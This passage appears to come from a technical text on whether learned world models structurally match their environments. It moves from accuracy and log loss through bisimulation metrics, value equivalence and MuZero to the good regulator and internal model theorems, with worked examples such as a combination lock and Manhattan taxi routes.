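To measure how close the robot that stops counting comes to a perfect predictor, we need a score. Let a situation consist of a history h and the next action u, and let μ be a probability distribution over situations. The true probability of the next reading y is p(y | h, u), and the model's probability is q(y | h, u). The error rate is the probability that the model's most likely reading turns out wrong when the situation comes from μ, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. The log loss also takes account of the model's confidence:

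L(q) = E[−log q(y | h, u)],

where E averages over the situations in μ and the readings that follow them. The loss has two parts,

L(q) = L(p) + E[D(p ‖ q)],

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the two distributions over the next reading. The first part comes from chance, and no model can avoid it. The second is zero exactly when q agrees with p in every situation that μ can produce.

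Suppose the environment is deterministic and every finite sequence of actions has some chance of occurring under μ. A model then has an error rate of zero exactly when it predicts the right reading after every sequence of actions, which is the same as bisimilarity. In a random environment, a model with the lowest possible log loss gives the right probabilities for all readings, but the hidden states may still differ, as they did for the two doors.

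A perfect score is weaker evidence of a structural match if μ leaves out some action sequences, because the model's predictions after those sequences could be anything. Even if μ includes every sequence, a nearly perfect score may be very weak evidence of a match.

### The lock

A lock has two buttons and eleven states, numbered 0 to 10. In each state from 0 to 9, one button moves the lock to the next state and the other resets it to 0. In state 10, either button returns the lock to 0. State 10 shows green, and all other states show white.

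If someone presses buttons at random, the lock spends half as much time in each state as in the one before. If it spends a share s of its time in state 10, it spends 2s in state 9, 4s in state 8 and so on up to 1,024s in state 0. These shares add up to 2,047s, so green appears on one step in 2,047. A single-state model that always predicts white is therefore 99.95% accurate. If it gives green a probability of 1/2,047 at every step, its log loss is about 0.004, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each colour a probability of 1/2.

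But no two states of the lock are bisimilar. For any two states, the button presses that take the higher one to green leave the lower one short of 10, so the smallest bisimilar model needs 11 states. The gap grows without limit as the lock gets longer. If the lock requires 20 right presses instead of 10, the one-state model is wrong about once in two million steps, while a bisimilar model needs at least 21 states.

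Accuracy can even favour the worse of two structures. Suppose a second model has all 11 states but swaps the two buttons in state 9, so that 20 of its 22 moves are right. Under random presses, the model predicts green once in 2,047 steps. The lock shows green equally often, but never on the same step, because the last press before green is a different button in each. The second model is therefore wrong on two steps in 2,047, twice as often as the one-state model. Yet someone using the second model to open the lock would get the first nine presses right, while the one-state model would give them no help.

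The scores also depend on the sequence of button presses. If the code uses both buttons and someone only presses one of them, green never appears and the one-state model is 100% accurate. If someone enters the code over and over, green appears on every eleventh step and the same model's accuracy falls to 91%.

Accuracy also doesn't show how a model arrives at its predictions. Like the table for tic-tac-toe, a complete table of button sequences would score 100%. Li and colleagues observe that heated debates about world models are really about how systems work, and often about whether good performance could extend beyond the test distribution.

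### Right moves, wrong odds

A model can also have the right structure and predict badly. Suppose a robot's model of the slippery corridor contains all four places and exactly the moves that can happen, but gives each move a 90% chance of failing when the true chance is 10%. The model meets the original forth and back conditions, which compare only what is possible. But when the robot moves left from place 2, the model predicts a white reading, which is wrong nine times in ten. Its log loss for this move is about 2.1, three times that of a coin-toss guess. Probabilistic bisimulation also compares probabilities, so it would reject the model.

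### Taxi routes in Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the first large demonstration of the gap between accuracy and structure. It studies networks that predict the next symbol in a sequence, such as the next turn of a taxi, and assumes that a finite automaton determines which sequences are valid. A network recovers the automaton if, after every valid sequence, it gives positive probability to exactly the valid continuations. This criterion ignores differences among the positive probabilities. In practice, the paper counts a symbol as possible if its probability is above a threshold, usually 0.01.

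"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proves that a network recovers the automaton if and only if it always gets the set of possible next symbols exactly right. A network can get that set nearly right without tracking the automaton's state. In the paper's example, two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

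Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations, an idea they take from the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Their compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. Their distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different states and looks at the shortest continuations that are valid after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network allows after the correct sequence and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real. The program that ignores the board passes the compression test perfectly but has a distinction recall of zero, so both tests are necessary.

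The researchers represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and wrote each ride as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths ("noisy"), and random walks. They then tested how often the transformers completed a valid ride when each turn had some probability of a detour, in which a random legal turn replaced the transformer's choice.

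| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid rides, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

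The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no network was perfect. The network trained on shortest paths also found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But its training rides never left the shortest route, and almost a third of its rides failed when detours were forced at 1% of turns. Random walks cover far more of the possible histories, and the network trained on them handled detours much better. It still completed 51% of rides when detours were forced at 75% of turns and always took the legal turn it ranked lowest.

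Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets where it could and added a false one only when a route required it. On the resulting map, some streets ran in directions that contradicted their labels, and some passed over other streets. As a control, they randomly changed turns in valid routes at the network's error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to Manhattan's, so the network's errors were not just random.

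Similar gaps appeared in other domains. A network trained on championship games of the board game Othello did badly on compression and distinction and failed immediately after detours, while one trained on synthetic games did well on all three. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about seating three people, but scored 21% on compression and 56% on distinction recall. These language-model results are from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models.

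### A right map and a lost place

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute what the taxi results show about the network's map. They found accurate internal representations of Manhattan's intersections and streets in the random-walk network, and they attribute its failures to errors in tracking its position in unfamiliar conditions. In training, a ride typically began nine moves from its goal, but the pairs of places used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart. Even so, the network made an illegal move on only 8.5% of these longer rides.

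The researchers also repeated the compression test on 146 pairs of routes. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, a decoder read the correct shared intersection from the network after each route. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the goal farther away, which made the continuations longer, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The score therefore depends heavily on how hard the continuations are, as well as on whether the network treats the two routes as ending at the same place. Strengthening the internal signal for the correct position raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate for rides with detours from 63% to 72%.

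This is good evidence against the idea that the network has a jumbled map, although Vafa and colleagues report that their reconstructed maps looked similar when the starts and goals followed the training distribution. The network still doesn't match Manhattan's behaviour, because a bisimulation has to hold after every move. A robot with a perfect copy of the corridor likewise fails if its remembered position sometimes jumps to the wrong place. Unlike a robot with a bad map, it wouldn't need to learn a new one, only to keep track of where it is.

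A different training objective can improve the structural match. *Next-latent prediction* trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next symbol. On the taxi data, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that every network it compares, with or without this objective, scored 100% on legal next turns, while their compression and detour scores differed. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of two networks of the same size, the objective raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.56 but about halved how often the network lost track of its position.

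### Orbits and forces

Predicting well on one task doesn't guarantee that a network has learned something it can use on another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a network further on a few examples of a new task whose answers depend only on the state of the world. If the network has learned to track that state, it should generalise by giving the same answer for two histories that end in the same state, and often different answers for histories that end in different states.

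Their main example is a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. When the researchers then trained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different, nonsensical law in each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method given the true states recovered Newton's law in all five.

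Missing information about mass doesn't seem to explain the poor results. A planet is so light compared with its sun that its mass hardly affects its path, so positions alone are practically useless for distinguishing two systems that differ only in this mass. But the researchers supplied two true force values from each test system, which would let a network work out the unknown factor. They also repeated the study with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions do reveal the masses, and the results were no better.

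The same paper includes a version of the corridor with up to five places and no moves into walls. All the networks made only legal moves in it, but the transformer scored 0.48 out of 1 for giving the same answers in the same place and 0.68 for telling different places apart. It confused places more often when they allowed the same moves, as the three middle places do. This is like stopping partition refinement at the starting classes, before checking where the moves lead. In Othello too, networks tended to group boards with the same legal moves.

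These scores do not fully measure what a network has learned. Training on Othello games did not improve the transformer's scores on either measure, but it raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% on the new task of judging whether black or white had more pieces on the board. Across the five kinds of network, higher scores went with better performance on such tasks, though five is a small sample.

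In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure on orbits to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, which made distances hard to calculate and forces even harder. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop errors from building up.

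What their networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. With only the last two, a simple decoder could recover the force from the network almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). With 100, the decoder recovered the force less accurately (R² of about 0.9) but could recover the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

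For one planet orbiting a fixed sun of known mass, the planet's position and velocity can be calculated from its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and vice versa. The two descriptions also change in step as time passes, so they are isomorphic, and isomorphism gives no reason to favour Newton's law in this case. The law is preferable because it also covers other cases, such as planets that pull on each other. A structural match with one system does not guarantee this generality.

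### Searching for failures

A network can be accurate on typical sequences and still make errors that an opponent can easily find. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every valid sequence. They trained 24 networks on chess games, then played each one against a program that always chose the legal move most likely to lead to an illegal reply. On ordinary test games, the networks with the most training data made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time, but none of the 24 was sound. The program forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a standard network trained on 10 million random games.

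A network trained on 16 million human games did much better when games began with openings from its training data, making an illegal move in fewer than 40% of games. When each game began with 60 random legal moves instead, it made an illegal move in 86% of games. The network had apparently learned to stay close to sensible games, where it rarely had to apply the rules to an unusual position.

Another approach is to ask about the environment as a whole. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let 517 people and five frontier AI models of the time explore 43 small grid worlds without reward. They then tested both groups in altered versions of those worlds, where the tasks were to fill in hidden parts of a scene, notice when the rules changed, or plan a route to a goal. The people did much better, which the researchers attributed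 to differences in how the two groups explored and revised their beliefs.

Newer language models pass some tests that earlier ones failed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4 and other models of its time made up routes and went in loops when researchers tested them on shortcuts and detours. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026), GPT-5 explored every cell of medium-sized, partly hidden grids and reached the goal every time. The smaller GPT-5-mini explored at least 99% of the cells but never reached the goal. In *CheeseBench* (2026), which adapts laboratory tasks designed for rodents, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 87% of trials overall. It succeeded in every trial of a maze that requires keeping track of the arms already visited, while the best open-weight model succeeded in 10%.

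These are success rates on particular tasks, so they are averages too. A more direct test of structure is to have a language model write a world model as a program and compare it with a reference. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs that ran and passed the validity checks in all 27 attempts at modelling open-ended situations. Yet for one game, a valid program by Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.04 out of 1 for agreement with the reference structure. The two models also treated randomness differently, with chance involved in ten of the 11 Claude programs examined but only one of 11 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The results show that even strong models can pass a validity check without reproducing the intended structure. However, a low agreement score does not prove that a program behaves wrongly, because bisimilar systems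 can have very different structures.

### When accuracy is the better criterion

If we will use a model only in the situations where we tested it, accuracy is usually the better criterion. Ten more states would barely improve forecasts of the lock's colour under random presses, and the 11-state model with the swapped buttons would be a worse choice than the one-state model. Liu and colleagues' Keplerian network is the better choice for extending noisy orbits like those in its training data, and the shortest-path taxi network would work well in a city where streets never closed.

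Accuracy is also easier to measure because we only need new histories from the same distribution. The compression and distinction tests require the true automaton, which nobody has for proteins or economies.

A model's accuracy in testing also limits its error rate when people use it somewhat differently from how it was tested. If no situation is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, each contributes at most k times as much to the error rate, so the error rate in use is at most k times the measured one. For example, if k is 2, a model that was 99.95% accurate in testing will be at least 99.9% accurate in use.

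But k can be very large when an agent uses the model to choose its actions. Someone who knows the code makes green appear 186 times as often as random presses do, and the one-state model's error rate rises by the same factor. A robot that uses a model to open the lock stops pressing at random as soon as the model helps, so the accuracy measured under random presses no longer applies.

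## Approximate and task-relative matching

A high accuracy score can hide a large structural fault, as it did with the lock. Bisimulation, by contrast, requires probabilities to agree exactly, so a tiny discrepancy in one place can separate states throughout a model. In the slippery ring of eight places, where 1 and 5 are green, suppose that moves from place 5 fail with probability 0.100001 instead of 0.1. Partition refinement now separates 1 from 5, then 2 from 6 and 4 from 8, and finally 3 from 7. The smallest bisimilar model grows from four states to eight.

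Ferns, Panangaden and Precup point out in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first published in 2004) that the probabilities in Markov decision processes usually come from experiments or estimates, so requiring exact agreement is too strict. They replace the yes-or-no test of bisimilarity with a distance that is zero for bisimilar states and small for nearly bisimilar ones.

### The bisimulation distance

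Ferns and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the state x and receives a reward r(x, u) for taking action u there. Rewards take the place that readings had in probabilistic bisimulation, and the distance d softens its two conditions, now on rewards and next states:

d(x₁, x₂) = maxᵤ [ |r(x₁, u) − r(x₂, u)| + γ W_d(p(· | x₁, u), p(· | x₂, u)) ].

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later differences less weight. W_d is the transport distance between two distributions over next states. We can picture the first distribution as heaps of sand and the second as holes to fill, with the size of the heap or hole at each state equal to that state's probability. The work of moving sand from one state to another is the amount of sand times the distance d between the states, and W_d is the least total work needed to fill all the holes.

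For example, suppose state A pays 1 at every step, state B pays 0.9, and both always lead back to themselves. All the sand lies at A and the only hole is at B, so the transport distance is d(A, B) itself. With γ = 0.9, the equation becomes

d(A, B) = 0.1 + 0.9 d(A, B),

so d(A, B) = 1. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from it, with each later step discounted by a further factor of γ. This comes to 10 for A and 9 for B, so their values also differ by 1. (Ferns and colleagues give the reward difference a weight, for which 1 − γ is a natural choice. This would scale the distance in the example down to 0.1. The formula above uses a weight of 1, as many later papers do.)

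The definition refers to itself, because W_d depends on d. We can solve it by setting all distances to zero, calculating the right-hand side, and repeatedly substituting the results back in. For A and B, this gives 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and so on towards 1. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so there is only one solution, and 44 rounds bring this example within 0.01 of it. The method resembles partition refinement starting with all states in one class. After n rounds, the distances reflect only differences that appear in the first n rewards.

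Small changes in probability now have small effects. Suppose two doors each lead to either A or B, and the first leads to A with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.500001. The doors are not bisimilar, but only a millionth of the probability has to move from B to A to make them match, so their distance is less than a millionth.

### What a small distance guarantees

The distance between two states is at least as large as the difference between their values under the best possible policy:

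|V*(x₁) − V*(x₂)| ≤ d(x₁, x₂).

The proof is by induction. Let Vₙ(x) be the largest discounted reward the agent can expect from x in n steps.

1. V₀ is zero everywhere, so the bound holds for n = 0.
2. Suppose it holds for n. Moving an amount of probability from one next state to another changes the expected value of Vₙ by at most that amount times the distance between them. The expected values after action u therefore differ by at most W_d.
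3. Taking u in x₁ and in x₂ then gives totals that differ by at most the reward difference plus γW_d, which is at most d(x₁, x₂). The best action in one state can't beat the same action in the other by more than this, so the bound holds for n + 1.

Letting n grow without limit gives the result for V*.

States with similar values can still be far apart. Suppose the robot in the corridor earns 1 for every step it starts at the green place and nothing elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. The best policy is to keep going left, which makes place 1 worth 10 and place 2 worth 9. Yet the distance between them is about 5.3, because the definition takes the maximum over actions, including ones the best policy would never choose. Here the maximum comes from going right and left in turn forever, which keeps the two places apart for longest.

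We can use the distance to build a smaller model by merging nearby states. If every state in a cluster lies within ε of a chosen centre, merging changes the values by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 this is 20ε, so the guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. In a small grid of 25 cells, Ferns and colleagues found that the actual errors were smaller than their bounds but followed the same pattern. They also tried a simpler distance that counts any two non-bisimilar states as 1 apart when comparing transition probabilities. It was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, but it kept much of the brittleness that the transport distance removes. At a high discount factor, it jumped from merging nothing to merging everything as the tolerance increased.

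### Reward in place of observation

Matching rewards instead of readings changes what the agent's state has to mirror. Suppose a screen on the corridor wall shows a film. An internal system that matches all the robot's readings must track both the film and the robot's place. If the robot earns rewards only for reaching the green end, an internal system that matches rewards can ignore the film. When place 5 in the ring of eight was painted white, the ring no longer matched the ring of four, but if places 1 and 5 still give the same reward, a four-state memory can still predict every reward.

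What counts as a match therefore depends on the task. A memory that is perfect for reaching the green end may be useless to a robot that has to describe the film. Comparing rewards can also require distinctions the agent can't make, for instance if one of several identical white places contains a prize the robot can't sense. Ferns and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the agent sees the state.

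In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) want to simplify simulated worlds for testing AI agents without any agent being able to tell the simplified world from the full one. This requires a stricter criterion than matching rewards alone, so their definition compares everything the agent receives, which may include both an observation and a reward. A world that preserved only the rewards could leave out a film playing on a screen, and an agent watching the screen would notice.

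If an environment gives the same reward everywhere, comparing states by reward makes every distance zero and collapses all states into one, leaving nothing for the agent to mirror. More generally, *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) shows that no distance can exceed the difference between the largest and smallest rewards divided by 1 − γ.

In 2020, Pablo Samuel Castro proposed a version of the distance that avoids the maximum over actions. It fixes a policy and compares the rewards and next states the policy produces on average. For a robot that always goes left, places 1 and 2 in the corridor are 1 apart, which equals the difference in their values. But this version can put different places at distance zero even when rewards vary. A robot that always goes right from place 2, 3 or 4 never receives a reward, so these three places are at distance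 zero from one another. A robot that relied on these distances would lose the information it needs to find the green place.

### Teaching a network to ignore the background

In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to turn camera images into lists of numbers, so that the distance between two lists approximates the bisimulation distance for the current policy. For each pair of images, training pushes the distance between their lists towards the difference in reward plus the discounted transport distance between the predicted next lists. The policy takes these lists as input and improves at the same time.

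They tested the method on simulated robots in nine environments. With plain backgrounds, another method that learned to reconstruct the images generally did best. When natural videos played behind the robots, the bisimulation method did substantially better than the other methods, over ten training runs per method. In a driving simulator, cars using the bisimulation method covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for a method that learned directly from the images and 107 for another learned representation. But the cars using that other representation crashed less violently.

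A representation the network learned for walking also worked for standing and running. Zhang and colleagues argue that it would not work for picking up objects, because a reward for walking does not train the network to represent objects.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong later showed that the method works poorly when rewards are rare. In one test, an agent had to balance a pole on a cart but earned rewards only within 1% of the usual range of angles. Zhang and colleagues' method failed, while a standard method without bisimulation succeeded. The theory predicts a collapse if the agent sees no rewards early in training, but in this test the distances grew out of control. The network's predicted next states could lie outside the range of real states, and using them to set new distances widened the range further.

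They fixed the growth by capping distances at the theoretical maximum. To prevent collapse, they added a reward for reaching states that the network had predicted badly, and they trained the representation so that two successive states reveal the action taken between them. With these changes, their agents learned a simulated robot task with rare rewards and a video background, on which the original method made no progress in five runs. Both changes that prevent collapse restore information about the environment that the task's reward doesn't supply.

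*Action-bisimulation*, the method in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024), compares states by what the agent can control, immediately and over later steps. This suits an agent that doesn't yet know its task and still lets the agent ignore a film it cannot influence.

### Value equivalence

If an agent will use a model only to calculate values, even a small bisimulation distance may be more than it needs. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the calculation that planning programs repeat. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman operator T_π produces a new function,

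(T_π v)(x) = E[r(x, u) + γ v(x′)],

where π chooses u and x′ is the next state. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if it gives the same result as the environment for every policy and function in those sets.

This is weaker than bisimulation because it compares only averages. Suppose a corridor leads with equal probability to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step or to one that gives no reward. A model has the corridor always lead to a third room that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the rooms have values of 10, 0 and 5, so the model gives the corridor the right value even though it always predicts the wrong room. The bisimulation distance between the real and modelled corridors is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because all the probability has to move a distance of 5 and γ discounts that distance.

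Adding policies and functions makes the requirement stricter, and only a perfect model meets it for all policies and all functions. A function that is 1 in the third room and 0 elsewhere rules out the model above. For the corridor with four places and two actions, a full model has 32 transition probabilities. If we test the policies "always left" and "always right", each independent function imposes eight equations on these probabilities, so four independent functions determine them all.

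Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict the next state. They trained both kinds on data from random actions and limited their complexity. Policies based on the value-equivalent models did better in two small games, most clearly when the limits were tight, and mostly did better at balancing a pole. When a model cannot represent everything, it works better if its capacity is used for what the planner needs.

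In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) consider models that give each policy its correct long-run value but need not match the Bellman operator on other functions. Even when the condition covers all policies, many such models can exist, and the best policy in any of them is also best in the real environment. For example, the film on the corridor wall could run backwards in one model and stand still in another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the approach as "task-relevant misspecification", since the model may predict observations incorrectly as long as it gives the correct values.

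### MuZero on unfamiliar policies

MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, learns a model of this general kind. It is trained to predict rewards, values and its own choice of actions, but not the next observation. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether MuZero's models are value equivalent by training 80 agents on three tasks and comparing the rewards their models predicted with the true ones.

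The predictions were accurate over a few steps but got worse over longer sequences, even when the agents followed their usual policy and the sequences were no longer than those used in training. In a ranking of all possible action sequences of a fixed length, the error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In two of the three tasks, models from early in training also made large errors about the better policies that the same agents followed later.

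These errors limited how much the agents could gain from planning. A learned policy normally guides MuZero's search through possible futures towards promising actions. He and colleagues compared this with a search that initially favoured no action. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with random continuations inside the model in both searches.

| Task | Agents | Free search | Guided search |
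|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 30 | Worked partly, far worse than with a true model | Better than the learned policy alone |
| Landing a spacecraft | 30 | Failed completely | Better than the learned policy alone |
| Breakout, an Atari game | 20 | Failed completely | No better than the learned policy alone |

Guidance kept the search among familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. Even so, the improvement in the first two tasks was much smaller than with a true model of the environment.

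The results concern what this training method achieves, not the definition of value equivalence, but they show a practical difficulty with choosing a set of policies. The 2021 theorem guarantees the best policy if the model is right about all deterministic policies. If the set leaves out even one, the guarantee can fail, because that one might be the best. An agent that learns from its own behaviour has little data about policies it hasn't tried, which are the ones it needs to evaluate to improve. He and colleagues leave open whether agents also trained on other objectives, such as predicting observations, do better.

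### Matching only what plans can achieve

*Computational Aspects of Plan-Dependent Model Equivalence* (Areces, Fervari and Mondejar, 2026) compares systems by what an agent knows how to do with a given set of plans, which are sequences of actions. An agent knows how to reach a goal from some starting condition if it has a plan that, from every state that meets the condition, never gets stuck and always ends at the goal. If the agent can't tell several plans apart, all of them have to work.

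One version of bisimulation compares where plans lead instead of matching the two systems move by move. It still pairs states with the same labels, and every state must have a partner. If a plan in one system leads from every state with certain labels into some set of states, a plan in the other must lead from the partners of those starting states into the partners of that set. The two plans can differ in length, and the states they pass through along the way don't have to match.

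Suppose the robot in the corridor has only one plan, to go left three times, which takes it to the green place from anywhere. Relative to this plan, the corridor is equivalent to a system with two states, green and white, and a single action that always leads to green. This system merges all three white places, although no two places in the corridor are bisimilar in the ordinary sense. We can tell from the smaller system that the robot can reach the green place, but not how many steps it will take.

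This looser match is harder to check than ordinary bisimulation, which compares states in pairs. The looser definition treats every combination of labels as a possible starting condition, and each additional kind of label doubles the number of combinations. Areces and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems where a "no" answer has a short, easily checked proof. However, finding a smallest equivalent system takes only polynomial time.

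### Comparing an agent with itself

Language-model agents often behave differently when they repeat the same task. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) adapt the bisimulation distance to measure this. They compare two independent runs from the same point in a conversation, replacing the difference in reward with a difference in meaning. At each step, a language classifier scores the two actions 0 if they imply each other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The measure is the expected discounted sum of these scores.

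The transport distance would always be zero here because the two runs have the same distribution, so the researchers pair the runs at random instead. The distance from an agent to itself is then 1/2 if the agent tosses a coin between two contradictory answers and stops, and zero if its actions always mean the same thing.

They trained a network to estimate this distance and used the estimate as a reward for making agents more consistent. On two benchmarks of tool use, variation in performance between runs fell by up to 50.5% in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and final progress on the tasks improved in all eight. The definition of the distance doesn't guarantee better progress, since it never compares the agent's behaviour with the world, so an agent that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score.

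## Whether successful control requires a matching internal model

An agent can be consistent whatever the world is like, but whether it can keep a room warm or reach a chosen place depends on how its environment responds. This suggests that a successful agent must contain a model of its environment. The surpriseless theorem derived a match from perfect prediction, and other theorems are attempts to derive one from success at a task.

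### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's paper of 1970 has its claim as its title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A system is in a random state s. The regulator sees s and gives a response r with probability p(r | s), and s and r together determine an outcome z. A good regulator makes the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

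as small as possible. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied.

For example, suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and the outcome is the temperature of a room.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool | Close the shutters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20° | 10° | 0° | 20° |
| Mild | 30° | 20° | 10° | 20° |
| Hot | 40° | 30° | 20° | 20° |

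The shutters can be ignored for now. A regulator that heats in cold weather, does nothing in mild weather and cools in hot weather keeps the room at 20°, so the entropy is zero. If in cold weather it tossed a coin to decide between heating and doing nothing, the room would be at 10° one time in six, and the entropy would be 0.65 bits.

The general proof has three steps.

1. Suppose that in some state a regulator chooses at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes, z and z′, and that z is at least as probable overall as z′.
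2. If the regulator always gave the response that leads to z, probability would move from z′ to z. This makes the distribution more uneven and lowers the entropy, so the original regulator was not a good one.
3. A good regulator therefore randomises only between responses with the same outcome. Conant and Ashby count such randomness as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the response is a function of the state.

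With the shutters available, a regulator could toss a coin in cold weather to choose between heating the room and closing the shutters, and the room would still be at 20°. Conant and Ashby's theorem excludes this regulator only by requiring simplicity. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, therefore object that the theorem covers only some good regulators, despite the "every" in its title.

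A function of the state may also be constant, in which case it carries no information about the state. Each kind of weather now has two responses that give 20°, so there are eight perfect regulators that don't randomise. One of them closes the shutters whatever the weather. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and concludes that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model.

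Even a regulator whose responses vary need not match the system's dynamics, because the set-up has only one round. Suppose the weather follows the seasons, with a cold winter, a mild spring and autumn, and a hot summer. Without shutters, the perfect regulator heats in winter, cools in summer, and does nothing in spring and autumn. Doing nothing is then followed by cooling after spring but by heating after autumn, so the map from seasons to responses is not a homomorphism onto any deterministic system. The regulator needs no memory because it sees the current weather each time.

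### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) changes the theorem's set-up so that the regulator needs a memory. The regulator receives an observation y that gives only partial information about the state s, and it stores something in memory. Later it receives a description of which of many possible games it is playing, and it must respond using only that description and its memory. If the games are varied enough, a regulator that plays all of them as well as possible must store all the information y gives about s. The smallest such memory has exactly one state for each possible distribution p(s | y).

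To see why, suppose that two observations lead to different distributions, p and p′. Consider a game where refusing to play pays nothing and playing pays p(s) − p′(s) − c. The expected payoff from playing is higher under p than under p′ by

Σ (p(s) − p′(s))²,

which is positive. For a suitable c, it is therefore better to play after one observation and to refuse after the other. A regulator with the same memory in both cases would get one of them wrong.

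Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem is a much better argument for a model than the original, since it requires the regulator's memory to be equivalent to a belief state. However, the belief concerns a single state, not how states follow one another, and the result assumes that the regulator has to prepare for many games. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a reply to Wentworth, argues that for a fixed goal it is enough to model the utility of each policy, as with value equivalence.

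### The internal model principle

Control theorists have a stronger result about regulators that act over time. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a version for linear systems in 1976. For example, suppose a heater has to cancel a constant heat loss d but can sense only the error e = d − c, where c is its current output.

If the next output is always half the present error, the room settles with an error of two thirds of d. The error can't disappear, because the heating would then stop too. A better controller adds half the error to its previous output:

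c′ = c + e/2.

This halves the error at every step. Once the error is gone, the heater keeps producing the right amount of heat without any outside signal. Its rule is then to keep its output constant, which is also the rule the heat loss follows.

If the disturbance changes sign at every step, so that the room alternately loses and gains heat, the controller above leaves an error a third larger than if the heater were off. The rule c′ = −(c + e/2), where a negative output means cooling, again halves the error at each step. To cancel a lasting disturbance completely, the controller has to contain something that can generate the same pattern by itself.

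*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* includes the version that engineers use, with signals written as ratios of polynomials. Let R be the signal that the output should follow, and let N/D describe the combined response of the controller and the machine it controls. The error is then

R / (1 + N/D) = RD / (N + D).

A constant signal or a steady oscillation puts a factor in the denominator of R that stops the error from dying away. The error can die away only if D contains the same factor, which cancels the one in R.

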